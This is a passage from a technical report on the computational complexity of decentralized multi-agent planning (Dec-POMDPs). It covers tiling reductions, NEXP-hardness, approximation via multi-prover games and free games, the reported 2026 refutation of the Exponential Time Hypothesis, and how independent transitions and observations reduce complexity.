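The 2002 construction avoids this by computing the relation only after the agents have chosen their tiles. By then the state no longer contains the addresses, so the agents have to supply them again, and the environment needs a way to penalize false ones. The paper's example uses a 4 × 4 board with three tile types. Each of the 16 cells has a 4-bit address, where bits 0 and 1 give the column and bits 2 and 3 give the row, both with the low bit first. One run goes as follows.

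1. **Select (1 step).** The environment picks one bit position in each agent's address at random and fixes its value. In the sample run it picks bit 2 for agent 1 and bit 1 for agent 2, and sets both to 1. These are the only address bits it will remember. Without them it would have nothing to compare the agents' later reports with, and the agents could lie freely.
2. **Generate (5 steps).** Agent 1 receives the bits 1, 0, 1, 0, which stand for column 1, row 1. Agent 2 receives 0, 1, 1, 0, which stand for column 2, row 1. Apart from the two selected bits, these are coin tosses that the state forgets at once, which prevents the state set from growing exponentially. Any cell can come up, so the agents can't prepare for only part of the board.
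3. **Query (1 step).** Each agent names a tile, and the state stores both answers. Agent 1 names tile-0 and agent 2 names tile-1. The relation between the cells has not been worked out yet, so the agents can't tailor their answers to it.
4. **Echo (4 steps).** The agents repeat their addresses bit by bit while the automata compare them. The pairs are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), the pattern for horizontal neighbours. If an agent gets its selected bit wrong, the team receives −1. This phase spares the environment from having to store the addresses.
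5. **Test (1 step).** The environment applies the rule for horizontal neighbours to the stored tiles. H allows tile-1 to the right of tile-0, so there is no penalty. This prevents the agents from using two different tilings, or a single tiling that breaks a rule.

The run takes 12 steps. In general the horizon is 4 log₂ n + 4, so the board with a trillion cells takes 84 steps. Doubling the length of the addresses squares the number of address pairs but multiplies the number of states by only about 32.

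For this to be a Dec-MDP, every part of the state must be visible to at least one agent. Both agents see the phase, the step counter and the output of the automata. Each agent also sees the tile it chose, along with the position and value of the bit selected from the other agent's address. Each agent therefore knows which bit of its partner's address the environment will check, but not which bit of its own.

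### Why the answers must come from one consistent tiling

If a consistent tiling exists, the agents can agree on it beforehand, answer from it and echo truthfully, and never incur a penalty. The converse is harder to prove. No reward in the process is positive, so a joint policy whose expected reward is zero has no chance of a penalty. Bernstein and colleagues show that any such policy must contain a consistent tiling.

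The proof begins with the echoes. Suppose that after some history agent 1 gives the wrong value for bit 3 of its address. Agent 1 doesn't know which of its bits the environment remembers, so there is another possible run that looks identical to agent 1 but in which the environment remembers bit 3 and the team incurs the penalty.

But agent 2 does know which bit it is, and both agents see the output of the automata change as they echo. Agent 2 could use its echoes to tip off agent 1 only by echoing a false bit, which is just as risky for agent 2. To rule this out, the proof considers the first lie that either agent tells. All the echoes before it were truthful, so they depend only on the addresses and can't have carried a hint about which bits the environment remembers. The first lie is therefore never safe, and a policy with zero expected reward contains no lies.

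The next step is to extract a tiling from the agents' answers. This takes care because each agent has seen one bit of its partner's address and might use it. On the 4 × 4 board, that bit can be in any of four positions and have either value, so an agent can face eight different queries about each cell. In four of them, the bit matches the agent's own address, so its partner could have the same cell. Bernstein and colleagues call these queries "dangerous".

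Each agent has four dangerous queries about any given cell. All 16 pairs of these queries can occur in a run where both agents have that cell, and the test then requires their tiles to match. All eight queries must therefore get the same tile. Since this tile depends only on the cell, the answers to dangerous queries define a single tiling f of the whole board.

When a query isn't dangerous, the agent knows that its partner has a different cell, and it may depart from f. In the sample run, agent 1 knows this because bit 1 of its own address is 0 and it has seen that bit 1 of agent 2's address is 1, so agent 2 must be in another column. Does this freedom let a team succeed with an inconsistent tiling?

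It doesn't, because neighbouring cells always share at least one address bit. The cells in the sample run are in the same row, so they share bits 2 and 3. In some runs with the same two cells, the environment selects bit 2 for both agents. Each agent then sees a bit that matches its own address, both answer according to f, and the test applies H to those two tiles. The same argument works for every pair of neighbours and for the corner cell, so if f broke a rule anywhere, the team would risk a penalty. A joint policy with zero expected reward therefore exists exactly when a consistent tiling does.

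This also explains why joint observability doesn't make the problem easier. At the query step, the agents' observations together reveal the current state, but by then the state contains only two bits of the addresses. Agent 1 would need to know which cell agent 2 was told about, and that information is only in agent 2's memory.

Goldsmith and Mundhenk show how much of the difficulty comes from memory. If each agent's actions may depend only on its latest observation, deciding whether a team can achieve a positive expected reward is NP-complete, as it is for a single agent with the same restriction. The problem is in NP because a policy without memory is a short table that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time.

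### What the theorem proves outright

Some consequences of the theorem need no further assumption, while others rest on conjectures about complexity classes.

| Consequence | Status |
|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm solves every Dec-POMDP | Proved, since P ≠ NEXP |
| Some yes-answers have no short proof that a computer could check in polynomial time | Proved, since NP ≠ NEXP |
| No polynomial-time procedure turns every Dec-POMDP into an equivalent MDP | Proved, since P ≠ NEXP |
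| No polynomial-time procedure turns every Dec-POMDP into an equivalent POMDP | True if PSPACE ≠ NEXP, which nobody has proved |
| Some Dec-POMDPs take more than exponential time to solve | True if EXP ≠ NEXP, which nobody has proved |

In practice, the second row means that some teams have a joint policy good enough to reach their threshold, but none that is both compact, such as a short program for each agent, and easy to evaluate. If every team that could reach its threshold had such a policy, the policy would serve as a short proof of each yes-answer, which the theorem rules out.

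For the fourth row, Bernstein and colleagues claim only "stronger evidence" that no efficient conversion to a POMDP exists. Inefficient conversions do exist. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes an exact translation of any Dec-POMDP into a single-agent MDP with no randomness. The MDP's states, called "occupancy states", are probability distributions over the original states and the agents' histories. The translation preserves the best achievable value, but the number of histories, and therefore the size of a single occupancy state, grows exponentially with the horizon.

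The two versions of the paper differ slightly on the last row. In 2000 Bernstein and colleagues wrote that solving these problems would "most likely" take doubly exponential time, but in 2002 they claimed only that it takes more than exponential time if EXP ≠ NEXP. The later wording is safer because EXP ≠ NEXP alone doesn't rule out running times between exponential and doubly exponential. The theorem's proof doesn't use the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so refuting that hypothesis doesn't affect the theorem.

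### When the team never stops

With an infinite horizon, the threshold question becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every instance. Bernstein and colleagues derive this from a 1999 result that the question is undecidable for a single agent in a POMDP under several ways of adding up rewards.

The difficulty arises even for an agent that always receives the same observation, whose plan is just a sequence of actions. To find out whether some sequence, of any length, succeeds with a probability above a given threshold, a computer can try longer and longer sequences until it finds one that works. If none works, the computer needs to know the length at which it can safely stop searching, and theorists have proved that no algorithm can compute such a limit in every case.

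A POMDP is a Dec-POMDP with one agent, so infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs are undecidable too. For Dec-MDPs, Bernstein and colleagues reuse the trick from their three-agent proof and give a POMDP a dummy second agent, which sees the state but can't affect the transitions or rewards. The agents' observations together reveal the state, so this is a two-agent Dec-MDP, and it is exactly as hard as the original POMDP.

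Discounting, which shrinks each reward by a fixed factor per step of delay, makes the undecidability less damaging. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the factor is 0.9, everything after the first hundred steps is worth less than 0.0003 in total. A planner can ignore those later steps and compute the best value to within that margin. No algorithm can always settle the exact comparison with K, because the best value may equal K, and then no margin is small enough.

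### Two teams against each other

All the agents so far have shared one goal. In 2007, Goldsmith and Mundhenk studied competition between two teams of equal size. They asked whether the first team has policies that give each of its members a positive expected reward, whatever policies the second team adopts. When each team has at least two members, this question is complete for NEXP with an NP oracle. That class contains the problems a computer could solve by guessing and checking in exponential time if it had a subroutine, the oracle, that answered any NP question in a single step.

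For the upper bound, the computer again starts by guessing, this time the first team's policies. It builds these policies into the environment and adds the full history to every state. The second team no longer needs memory, because its current observation includes everything it has seen. The enlarged problem is exponentially big, but checking whether some memoryless policy of the second team spoils the first team's result is an NP question in the size of that problem, so one call to the oracle answers it.

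For the lower bound, Goldsmith and Mundhenk use two boards. The first team has to tile one board in such a way that nobody can tile the other board starting from the first board's last row. Agents 1 and 2 answer questions about the first board, and agents 3 and 4 answer questions about the second. The first team's expected reward has three parts:

- It gets 1 for a consistent tiling of its own board, and a negative total if its tiling is inconsistent.
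- It loses 1 if the second team's tiling is consistent.
- It gets 1 if the second team's first row fails to match its own last row, and nothing if the rows match.

If the second team can continue the tiling, the first team's total is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. If it can't, either its tiling is inconsistent at some point or its first row doesn't match, and the first team's total is positive.

Competition raises the complexity class, but nobody has proved that the larger class contains any problem outside NEXP. If P equalled NP, the larger class's NP oracle would add nothing, and both classes would shrink to EXP. The hardness proof requires at least two agents on each side because it relies on questioning teammates separately to detect inconsistent answers. Goldsmith and Mundhenk left open how hard the problem is for one agent against another, or for one agent against many.

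## Is a nearly optimal joint plan easier to find?

A planner who can't find the best joint policy would usually accept one that is almost as good. Some NP-complete problems become easy when a nearly optimal solution is enough. For example, fast algorithms can find a set of items that fits in a suitcase and has a value within one percent of the maximum. Finding a nearly optimal joint policy is still hard in general, but the proofs in the previous section don't show this because they only separate perfect plans from imperfect ones.

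### Measuring the shortfall

V* is the expected total reward of the best joint policy. An additive ε-approximation is a joint policy whose expected total reward is at least V* − ε. A multiplicative c-approximation, with c between 0 and 1, achieves at least c · V*, which makes sense only if V* isn't negative.

Both definitions depend on how the modeller writes the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 makes an additive error bound of 1 a thousand times stricter. Adding a constant to every reward does not change additive errors but does change the ratios.

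The tiling game from 2000 shows how the size of the rewards affects additive approximation. The team receives −1 if its answers break a rule and 0 otherwise. A board with 2^20 cells on each side has 2^80 pairs of cells, so if no consistent tiling exists, the best expected reward is at most −2^−80. Multiplying the penalty by 2^81, a number that takes only 82 binary digits to write, makes the best value either 0 or at most −2, and an estimate with an error below 1 is enough to tell which. The theorem of Bernstein and colleagues therefore directly implies that additive approximation is NEXP-hard for any fixed ε.

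This result has little significance, however. Two cells drawn at random from that board are almost never identical or adjacent, so in the original game the team incurs the penalty less than once in a hundred billion runs, even if it breaks every rule it can. The value of every joint policy is therefore within a hundred-billionth of the best.

Hardness results for approximation ratios have a similar weakness. In Goldsmith and Mundhenk's version of the game, the best expected reward is 1 if a consistent tiling exists and negative if none does. An estimate that is correct to within any constant factor has the correct sign, so it shows whether a consistent tiling exists. The hardness therefore depends on where the modeller set zero on the reward scale.

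A more useful question is whether a planner can find a joint plan that falls short of the optimum by at most a constant fraction of the range of possible total rewards. Proving that this is hard requires games that the best team either wins for certain or loses a substantial part of the time. The tiling games don't qualify, because a team using a tiling with a single flaw loses on only a tiny fraction of the questions.

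### Two provers are a team

The games that do qualify come from the theory of interactive proofs. A verifier with limited computing time questions provers with unlimited computing power, who want the verifier to accept a claim whether or not it is true. Suppose two provers can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't talk once the questions start. They share a goal and each hears only its own question, so they face a team decision problem. The questions are the observations, the answers are the actions, and the payoff is 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 otherwise. The value of the game is the highest probability of acceptance that any pair of answering rules achieves.

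The clause/variable game is a simple case. It uses a 3-SAT formula, in which each clause places a condition on three variables. The verifier picks a clause at random and sends it to prover 1, then sends one of the clause's three variables to prover 2. The provers win if prover 1 gives values for the three variables that satisfy the clause and prover 2 gives the same value as prover 1 for its one variable. If some assignment satisfies the whole formula, the provers can always win by answering from it.

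Suppose instead that every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. Prover 2's rule gives each variable a value, so it is an assignment, and with probability at least 1/10 the verifier picks a clause that it violates. Prover 1 must then either violate the clause or disagree with prover 2 about at least one of the clause's three variables. The verifier asked prover 2 about that variable with probability at least 1/3, so the provers lose with probability at least 1/30.

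This gap exists only for formulas that are either satisfiable or far from satisfiable. An unsatisfiable formula may have an assignment that violates just one clause in a million. The PCP theorem, from the early 1990s, removes this limitation by giving an efficient way to rewrite any 3-SAT formula. A satisfiable formula stays satisfiable, and an unsatisfiable one becomes a formula in which every assignment violates at least a constant fraction of the clauses.

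What this implies for teams depends on how the modeller writes the game down, as Aaronson, Impagliazzo and Moshkovitz explain in *AM with Multiple Merlins* (2014):

- **An explicit game** comes with a full payoff table, with an entry for every pair of questions and every pair of answers. Estimating its value to within a small constant is NP-hard. A one-step team problem in the form used earlier in this report is an explicit game, so settling for a nearly optimal joint policy doesn't make the problem tractable unless P = NP.
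- **An implicit game** comes with two short programs, one that draws the questions and one that judges the answers. The questions and answers can be long strings, so the table these programs stand for may be exponentially large. Estimating the value to within a small constant is then NEXP-hard.

The second result relies on the theorem MIP = NEXP, which László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved in 1991. Two provers who can't talk to each other can convince an efficient verifier of the yes-answers to exactly the problems in NEXP. With only one prover, the class is PSPACE. The complexity of planning rises in the same way, from PSPACE for one agent in a POMDP to NEXP for two in a Dec-POMDP.

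The central idea of the 1991 proof is to encode a huge object, such as a tiling, so that any flaw shows up almost everywhere. Each cell on the board with a trillion cells has a 40-bit address. Those bits become the 40 variables of a polynomial that gives the right tile number at every address and also has values at points that aren't addresses. In arithmetic modulo a prime near 4,000, two different polynomials of this kind agree on at most about one percent of all points, so changing a single tile changes the value at no less than about 99 percent of them. The verifier can therefore ask about random points, as long as it also checks that the answers come from one such polynomial and that the polynomial obeys the tiling rules. The original protocol took several rounds of questions, and later work reduced it to one question for each prover.

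A verifier can widen the gap through parallel repetition. It draws k pairs of questions independently, sends each prover its whole list at once, and accepts only if every pair of answers passes. If the original game's value is below 1, the repeated game's value shrinks exponentially as k grows. It can shrink more slowly than the kth power of the original value, because a prover can base each answer on all the questions in its list.

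### From long questions to a short list of states

These theorems don't yet cover Dec-POMDPs, whose tables list every state. With a short list of states, the environment can't store two long questions.

In *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems*, Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein (2003) proposed representing groups of agents as multi-prover protocols to study why coordination is hard. They showed that some of the complexity bounds on coordination can't be lowered even by approximation. Researchers usually cite this result as saying that approximating the best joint policy of a Dec-MDP remains NEXP-hard. That wording omits the size of the error, and the tiling game shows that whether such a statement is trivial depends on that size.

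Finding a joint plan whose value is within some constant fraction of the reward range of the optimum is intractable, even when the tables list every state. One argument for this, which may differ from the published proof, uses three agents. Agents 1 and 2 play the provers, and agent 3 does the verifier's bookkeeping.

1. The environment tosses the verifier's coins and shows them one at a time to agent 3, without storing them all.
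2. Agent 3 works out the two questions and writes down its calculation step by step where only the environment sees it. It then passes one question to agent 1 and the other to agent 2, bit by bit.
3. Agents 1 and 2 answer, also bit by bit, and agent 3 hears both answers.
4. Agent 3 writes down the verifier's judgement of the answers, again step by step.

Agent 3 could lie, so the environment picks one place in this record at random beforehand and checks it. As in the tiling proof, each entry in a computer's memory depends on only a few entries from the step before. The environment needs to store only those few symbols, the position of the check and a step counter, so polynomially many states are enough. The team fails if the check finds an error or the judgement is a rejection.

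If the answer to the original problem is yes, an honest team never fails. If the answer is no, the provers can win their game at most a third of the time, so in at least two thirds of the runs agent 3 either reports a rejection or lies somewhere. If the record has M places to check, a lie leads to failure with probability at least 1/M. The team therefore fails each round with probability at least 2/(3M).

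This gap is small, but M is only polynomial in the input size, so the environment can play 10M rounds in sequence. The new coins in each round are independent of what the agents remember from earlier rounds, so those memories can only act like shared random numbers, which don't help a team. The chance of getting through all the rounds is then at most (1 − 2/(3M))^(10M), which is below 0.002.

Suppose the team receives −1 at the end if it ever failed and 0 otherwise. The best value is then 0 for a yes-instance and below −0.998 for a no-instance. Estimating the value of a three-agent Dec-POMDP is therefore NEXP-hard, even if the estimate may be off by 49 percent of the reward range. If the team receives 1 for never failing and 0 otherwise, the same argument shows that approximating the best value within any constant factor is NEXP-hard, because adding rounds pushes the best value for a no-instance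 as close to zero as desired. Adding a dummy agent that sees the whole state turns the problem into a Dec-MDP, so joint observability doesn't make approximation easier either.

These results are about estimating the optimal value, but finding a nearly optimal joint policy isn't much easier. A computer can evaluate a given joint policy in exponential time. If it could also find a nearly optimal one in exponential time, evaluating that policy would give an estimate of the optimal value, and EXP would equal NEXP.

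### When the observations are independent

The verifier in the clause/variable game can catch the provers lying because it always asks prover 2 about a variable in prover 1's clause. Aaronson and colleagues studied free games, which remove this connection. In a free game, the verifier draws each prover's question uniformly at random, independently of the other's. In the corresponding team problem, each agent's observation gives it no information about what the other has observed.

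Finding the exact value of a free game is still hard. The colouring game becomes free if the referee draws two vertices independently and lets the agents win automatically whenever the vertices are neither identical nor adjacent. The agents can then win every time if and only if the graph is 3-colourable. The tiling game from 2000 is also free.

Approximation is another matter. Aaronson and colleagues give an algorithm that finds rules within ε of the best:

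1. Pick a small random set S of agent 1's possible questions.
2. Go through every way in which agent 1 could answer the questions in S.
3. For each of these, find agent 2's best rule on the assumption that agent 1's question comes from S.
4. Find agent 1's best reply to that rule, now for all of its questions, and keep the best pair of rules found.

At some point the algorithm tries the answers that the best joint policy gives on S. With those answers, for each question y that agent 2 might hear and each answer b, the average payoff over S is close to the average over all of agent 1's questions, just as a poll approximates the whole population. Agent 2 therefore picks an answer to every y that is nearly as good as the best one. Agent 1's final reply can only improve the result.

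Independence matters because the same sample of agent 1's questions has to work for every question y that agent 2 might receive. In a free game, agent 1's question has the same distribution whatever y is. In the original colouring game, agent 1's vertex must be either agent 2's vertex or one of its neighbours, and a small sample of a large graph would usually contain none of these.

The algorithm samples a number of questions proportional to log n / ε², where n is the size of the payoff table, and its running time is n^O(log n / ε²), which is called quasi-polynomial. For n = 2^20, n^(log₂ n) equals 2^400, far more than n³ = 2^60 but far less than 2^n, whose exponent is about a million. The algorithm's value is theoretical. If each agent has a million possible questions and three possible answers, a sample of about 800 questions is enough for an error of 0.2, so there are 3^800 sets of answers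 to try. That is far fewer than the 3^1,000,000 rules available to each agent, but still too many to try.

Aaronson and colleagues extend the method to k agents, which adds a factor of k² to the exponent. For implicit games, they prove that any polynomial number of provers can convince a verifier of no more than a single prover can if the questions are independent. The relevant class then falls from NEXP to AM, which is roughly NP with a verifier that can use randomness. They conclude that several provers are more powerful than one because their questions are correlated.

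The argument that no algorithm can approximate free games in polynomial time starts by turning the clause/variable game into a free game. The verifier sends prover 1 a random list of clauses and prover 2 an independent random list of variables, then checks any variable that appears in both. If a formula has 10,000 variables, a list of 100 clauses mentions about 300 of them, and on average about three of those will also be on a list of 100 variables. This is the birthday paradox, which is also why a group of 23 people probably includes two with the same birthday. Most of the proof is devoted to showing that the provers gain little from seeing whole lists at once.

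For a formula of size n, the lists need about √n entries, so the payoff table's size N is about 2^√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The quasi-polynomial time N^(log N) is then about 2^n. A substantially faster algorithm for free games would therefore solve 3-SAT in much less than 2^n steps, which was impossible under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a standard assumption in 2014. Aaronson and colleagues concluded that their algorithm was close to the best possible.

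### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the hypothesis is false. The company described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them. Its algorithm decides whether a formula with any fixed number of variables per clause can be satisfied, and also counts the satisfying assignments. According to Fortnow's account in Computational Complexity, the running time for n variables is 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)), apart from a polynomial factor. The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n as n grows, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. OpenAI also supplied a proof of a slightly weaker bound, written in Lean so that a computer can check every step.

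Anthropic published its own refutation a day later, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). That algorithm is deterministic, also counts solutions, and has a Lean proof too. An internal Claude model had found the algorithm's core on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens (word fragments), and the company's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler arguments by 28 October, and Cook (2026) reported another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

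None of this makes actual formulas easier to solve. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from the algorithm's parameters that it remains an exhaustive search until a formula has 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

What changes is the support for theorems that begin "assuming ETH". Among the results on approximate team planning, the damage is narrow.

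| Result | Rests on | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the value of an implicit game, or of a Dec-POMDP with three or more agents, to within a constant fraction of the range is NEXP-hard | Proved, through MIP = NEXP | Stands |
| Estimating the value of an explicit one-step game to within a small constant is NP-hard | Proved, through the PCP theorem | Stands |
| A quasi-polynomial algorithm approximates free games | Proved | Stands |
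| A polynomial algorithm for free games would solve 3-SAT in time of about 2^√n | Proved | Stands |
| Approximating free games takes time of about n^(log n) | ETH | Loses its support |
| Provers with independent questions need about √n bits of communication to prove a 3-SAT formula satisfiable | Protocol proved, optimality assumed ETH | Protocol stands, optimality loses its support |

Several related results, like the free-games bound, depend on ETH. *A Birthday Repetition Theorem and Complexity of Approximating Dense CSPs* (Manurangsi and Raghavendra, 2016) lists problems already known, through the birthday construction, to require quasi-polynomial time if ETH holds. They include approximate Nash equilibria and a signalling problem in zero-sum games.

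Fortnow points out that all the consequences of ETH may still be true, even though they have lost support. Fortnow adds that the new algorithm doesn't help with many other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. It doesn't by itself provide a faster way to approximate free games either. The fourth row of the table is also still some evidence against a polynomial algorithm for free games, because such an algorithm would reduce the exponent for 3-SAT from slightly less than n to roughly √n, a far bigger step than the one in October.

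A weaker assumption would restore most of the lost bound. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch suggests replacing ETH with the conjecture that, for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c). If this is true for some c above 1/2, free games have no polynomial-time approximation algorithm. With c = 3/4, the construction gives a lower bound of about N^√(log N), which is less than N^(log N) but more than any polynomial. For c below 1/2, the construction gives no useful bound, and the record of the past few months is a reason not to rely too heavily on any particular c.

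In early October, OpenAI released a proof, formalized in Lean, of another assumption about approximation, the unique games conjecture. Fortnow describes it among other results in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). In a unique game, each answer by one agent leaves exactly one winning answer for the other, as in the bit game described earlier. It is easy to tell whether a team can always win such a game, because each answer determines the next along a chain. Under the conjecture, the question becomes hard when a small error is allowed. With enough possible answers, it is then NP-hard to tell a team that can win almost always from one that can hardly ever win.

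### How bad can an agent-by-agent optimum be?

Planners who give up on approximating the best joint policy often look for an agent-by-agent optimum instead, which is a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing only its own part. Such a policy is not guaranteed to achieve any fixed fraction of the best payoff for all teams. In the robots' choice between north and south, for example, "both south" remains an agent-by-agent optimum even if the payoff for "both north" rises from 10 to a million.

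The tiger problem also has a bad agent-by-agent optimum. Suppose one step remains and neither agent has heard anything. If both listen, the team gets −2, the best average it can achieve. If both open the left door, it gets 20 or −50 with equal probability, an average of −15. If one agent switches to listening, the average falls to −46, and if it switches to the right-hand door, to −100. Neither agent can therefore improve the plan of both opening the left door by changing only its own action.

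More steps don't help the team escape. In the standard version of the problem, opening a door puts the tiger behind a random door again, and the agents hear nothing useful at that step. If agent 2 opens left at every step, agent 1 never learns anything, so its best option is to open left too. Over T steps the pair expects −15T, while a pair that always listened would get −2T.

Better starting points can help agent-by-agent planning. The algorithm for free games is a short run of such planning, repeated from many partial plans for agent 1. In each run, agent 2 makes a best reply, and then agent 1 does. If the agents keep taking turns after that, the payoff can't fall, so from at least one of those starting points they reach an agent-by-agent optimum within ε of the best joint policy. When the observations are correlated, no quasi-polynomial method can produce such a list of starting points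 for every explicit one-step game, unless every problem in NP has a quasi-polynomial algorithm.

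## Does planning become easier when agents barely affect one another?

In the hardness proofs for long problems, the environment links the agents closely by giving them related addresses and comparing their answers. Many real teams are linked more loosely. Two Mars rovers at sites a hundred kilometres apart can't block each other's way or see each other's tracks, and they are a team only because their results are scored together. Planning for such a pair is easier than for a general team, but a very small amount of further interaction makes it just as hard.

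### What independence means

Suppose the state splits into one local state per rover, s = (s₁, s₂), where s₁ covers rover 1's position, battery and samples. Three separate conditions can then hold.

- Transitions are independent if P(s₁', s₂' | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) = P₁(s₁' | s₁, a₁) · P₂(s₂' | s₂, a₂). If both rovers could push the same rock from opposite sides, this would fail.
- Observations are independent if Z(o₁, o₂ | a₁, a₂, s₁', s₂') = Z₁(o₁ | a₁, s₁') · Z₂(o₂ | a₂, s₂'). If one rover's lamp could light up what the other was looking at, this would fail.
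- Rewards are independent if, in the usual form, R(s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) = R₁(s₁, a₁) + R₂(s₂, a₂).

For larger teams each formula has one factor or term per agent, as in *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012).

If all three conditions hold in a Dec-MDP, the planner can solve a separate MDP for each rover. It generally can't do this when the shared reward isn't a sum of separate rewards for each rover. Suppose each rover has time to collect one sample. Basalt is worth 10, and a rover always finds it. Clay is worth 12, but a rover finds it with probability 0.6. If the values added up, both rovers should collect basalt, for a total of 20. Now suppose a second sample of the same material is worth only 2. Two basalt rovers then earn 12, two clay rovers earn 10.8 on average, and one of each earns 17.2 on average. The best choice for each rover now depends on what the planner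 has the other one collect.

Many problems don't fit a model with independent transitions and observations. *Exploiting Agent and Type Independence in Collaborative Graphical Bayesian Games* (2011) points out that such a model can't describe two robots carrying a chair.

### Why the current local state is enough

Goldman and Zilberstein showed in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2004) that the threshold question is NP-complete for Dec-MDPs with independent transitions and observations. The complexity drops from NEXP because each agent needs to remember less.

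First, each rover knows its own local state exactly. In a Dec-MDP, the two rovers' observations together determine the whole state. Rover 2's observation carries no information about s₁, so rover 1's observation alone must determine s₁.

Second, rover 1 can forget how it got there. Fix a policy for rover 2, and write q_t(s₂, a₂) for the probability that rover 2 is in local state s₂ and takes action a₂ at step t. Nothing that rover 1 sees changes these probabilities. (Both rovers start from a known state.) The expected reward when rover 1 takes action a₁ in state s₁ is therefore

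r_t(s₁, a₁) = Σ q_t(s₂, a₂) · R(s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂),

summed over s₂ and a₂. Rover 1 faces an ordinary MDP whose rewards change over time, so its best action depends only on s₁ and t. The tiger problem is different because both agents listen to the same tiger, so what one has heard is evidence about what the other has heard.

For a site with 10 locations, 5 actions and 10 steps, a policy that maps full histories to actions has 1,111,111,111 entries, while one that maps the current location and step to an action has 100. There are still 5^100 policies of the shorter kind, about 8 × 10^69, which is too many to try. But a computer can write down a guessed pair of policies, calculate the probabilities q_t for each rover separately, and add up the expected reward, all in polynomial time. With the usual cap on the horizon, this puts the problem in NP.

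The lower bound comes from the free version of the colouring game, in which the environment sends each agent to a random vertex independently of the other. That game is as hard as 3-colouring, even though the agents share only the reward.

Goldman and Zilberstein leave out features such as the weather, which both agents might observe and neither controls. The memory argument can fail when such a feature is present. If a storm on the first day buried one of two paths at rover 2's site, and both rovers saw the storm's direction, rover 1 would have to remember that direction to predict where rover 2 is now.

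### Teams with a goal

The two robots that have to meet on a grid belong to this NP-complete class if each senses its own cell exactly and they can't block each other. Meeting is also a goal, and Goldman and Zilberstein asked whether having a goal makes planning easier. In their goal-oriented problems, every action reduces the team's total reward, and the team receives an extra reward if it is in a goal state when time runs out.

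Giving the agents a goal does not by itself stop the problem from being NEXP-complete, because the tiling game becomes goal-oriented if the environment moves the agents to a goal state when their answers pass the final test.

A goal does make planning easier when transitions and observations are also independent. Suppose there is one goal state, such as both robots standing at the lander, and every action carries the same penalty, except that waiting at the goal carries none. Goldman and Zilberstein classify this problem as P-complete, because each robot can plan its own lowest-penalty route to the lander as if it were alone.

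That argument also requires the route with the lowest expected penalty to be the one most likely to get the robot there in time. Suppose the deadline is three steps. A shortcut reaches the lander in one step half the time and otherwise strands the robot past the deadline, while a safe route always takes three steps. If each step carries a penalty of 1, the average penalty is 2 for the shortcut and 3 for the safe route. The safe route is still better if the reward for meeting is large enough, and that threshold depends on how likely the partner is to arrive.

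With several possible meeting places, the planner can find a pair of routes for each place and keep the best pair. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that this is optimal, again with equal costs, if neither robot would ever gain by changing its destination on the way. But a robot that slips down a slope and ends up near a second meeting place may gain by changing course if its partner has a fair chance of ending up there too, even though the robots exchange no messages. In that case only the NP result applies.

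### When agents are unsure of their own local states

Real rovers may not know exactly where they are. If transitions and observations are independent but the observations don't reveal the state, the problem is a Dec-POMDP rather than a Dec-MDP. Goldman and Zilberstein left open whether this class is easier than NEXP and conjectured that an optimal policy depends on the entire observation history.

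No later paper seems to have settled the question explicitly, but a short argument shows that, with the usual cap on the horizon, the class is PSPACE-complete, as is planning for a single agent in a POMDP.

The argument uses the probabilities q_t again, now for both rovers. Because the rovers' histories are independent, the expected total reward is

Σ q_t(s₁, a₁) · q_t(s₂, a₂) · R(s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂),

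summed over all steps, local states and actions. Each rover's policy affects this total only through a table with one number per step, local state and action. The table is small even when the policy is exponentially long.

A computer can therefore go through rover 1's tree of histories one branch at a time. At each history it guesses an action, adds the history's contribution to the table and discards the guess. It then does the same for rover 2 and combines the two tables. This takes exponential time but only polynomial memory. Walter Savitch proved in 1970 that guessing doesn't let a computer with polynomial memory solve any more problems, so this problem can also be solved in polynomial memory without guessing. The class is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, since it includes every POMDP as the case in which rover 2 has nothing to do.

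By the same reasoning, a rover needs to remember only a belief about its own local state, because it faces a POMDP once its partner's policy is fixed.

This method fails in a general Dec-POMDP because the agents' histories are correlated, so the total no longer splits into two small tables. A common cause is enough to correlate them. In a network distributed POMDP (ND-POMDP), which *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) describes, several sensors might watch for an intruder. The intruder's position affects what each sensor observes, but no sensor can affect the intruder. *Introduction 2 DecPOMDP*, a set of notes, lists ND-POMDPs as NEXP-complete, citing a 2013 survey by Amato and colleagues.

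Goldsmith and Mundhenk's simplified tiling game shows why planning can be so hard even when agents barely affect one another. The agents' actions affect only the final reward, never the state or what either agent observes. The problem is still NEXP-hard because the addresses given to the two agents are related.

Many readers, including Garrido-Merchán, take the NP-completeness result to show that planning is far easier when agents are coupled only through rewards than when they are coupled through the dynamics. That is true of agents with unrelated observations, but agents who observe different parts of the same hidden process can face the full difficulty of decentralized planning without influencing each other at all.

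### Independent rewards, and interactions through a few events

In *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, Allen and Zilberstein (2009) proved that the problem is still NEXP-complete when the rewards split by agent but the transitions and observations don't.

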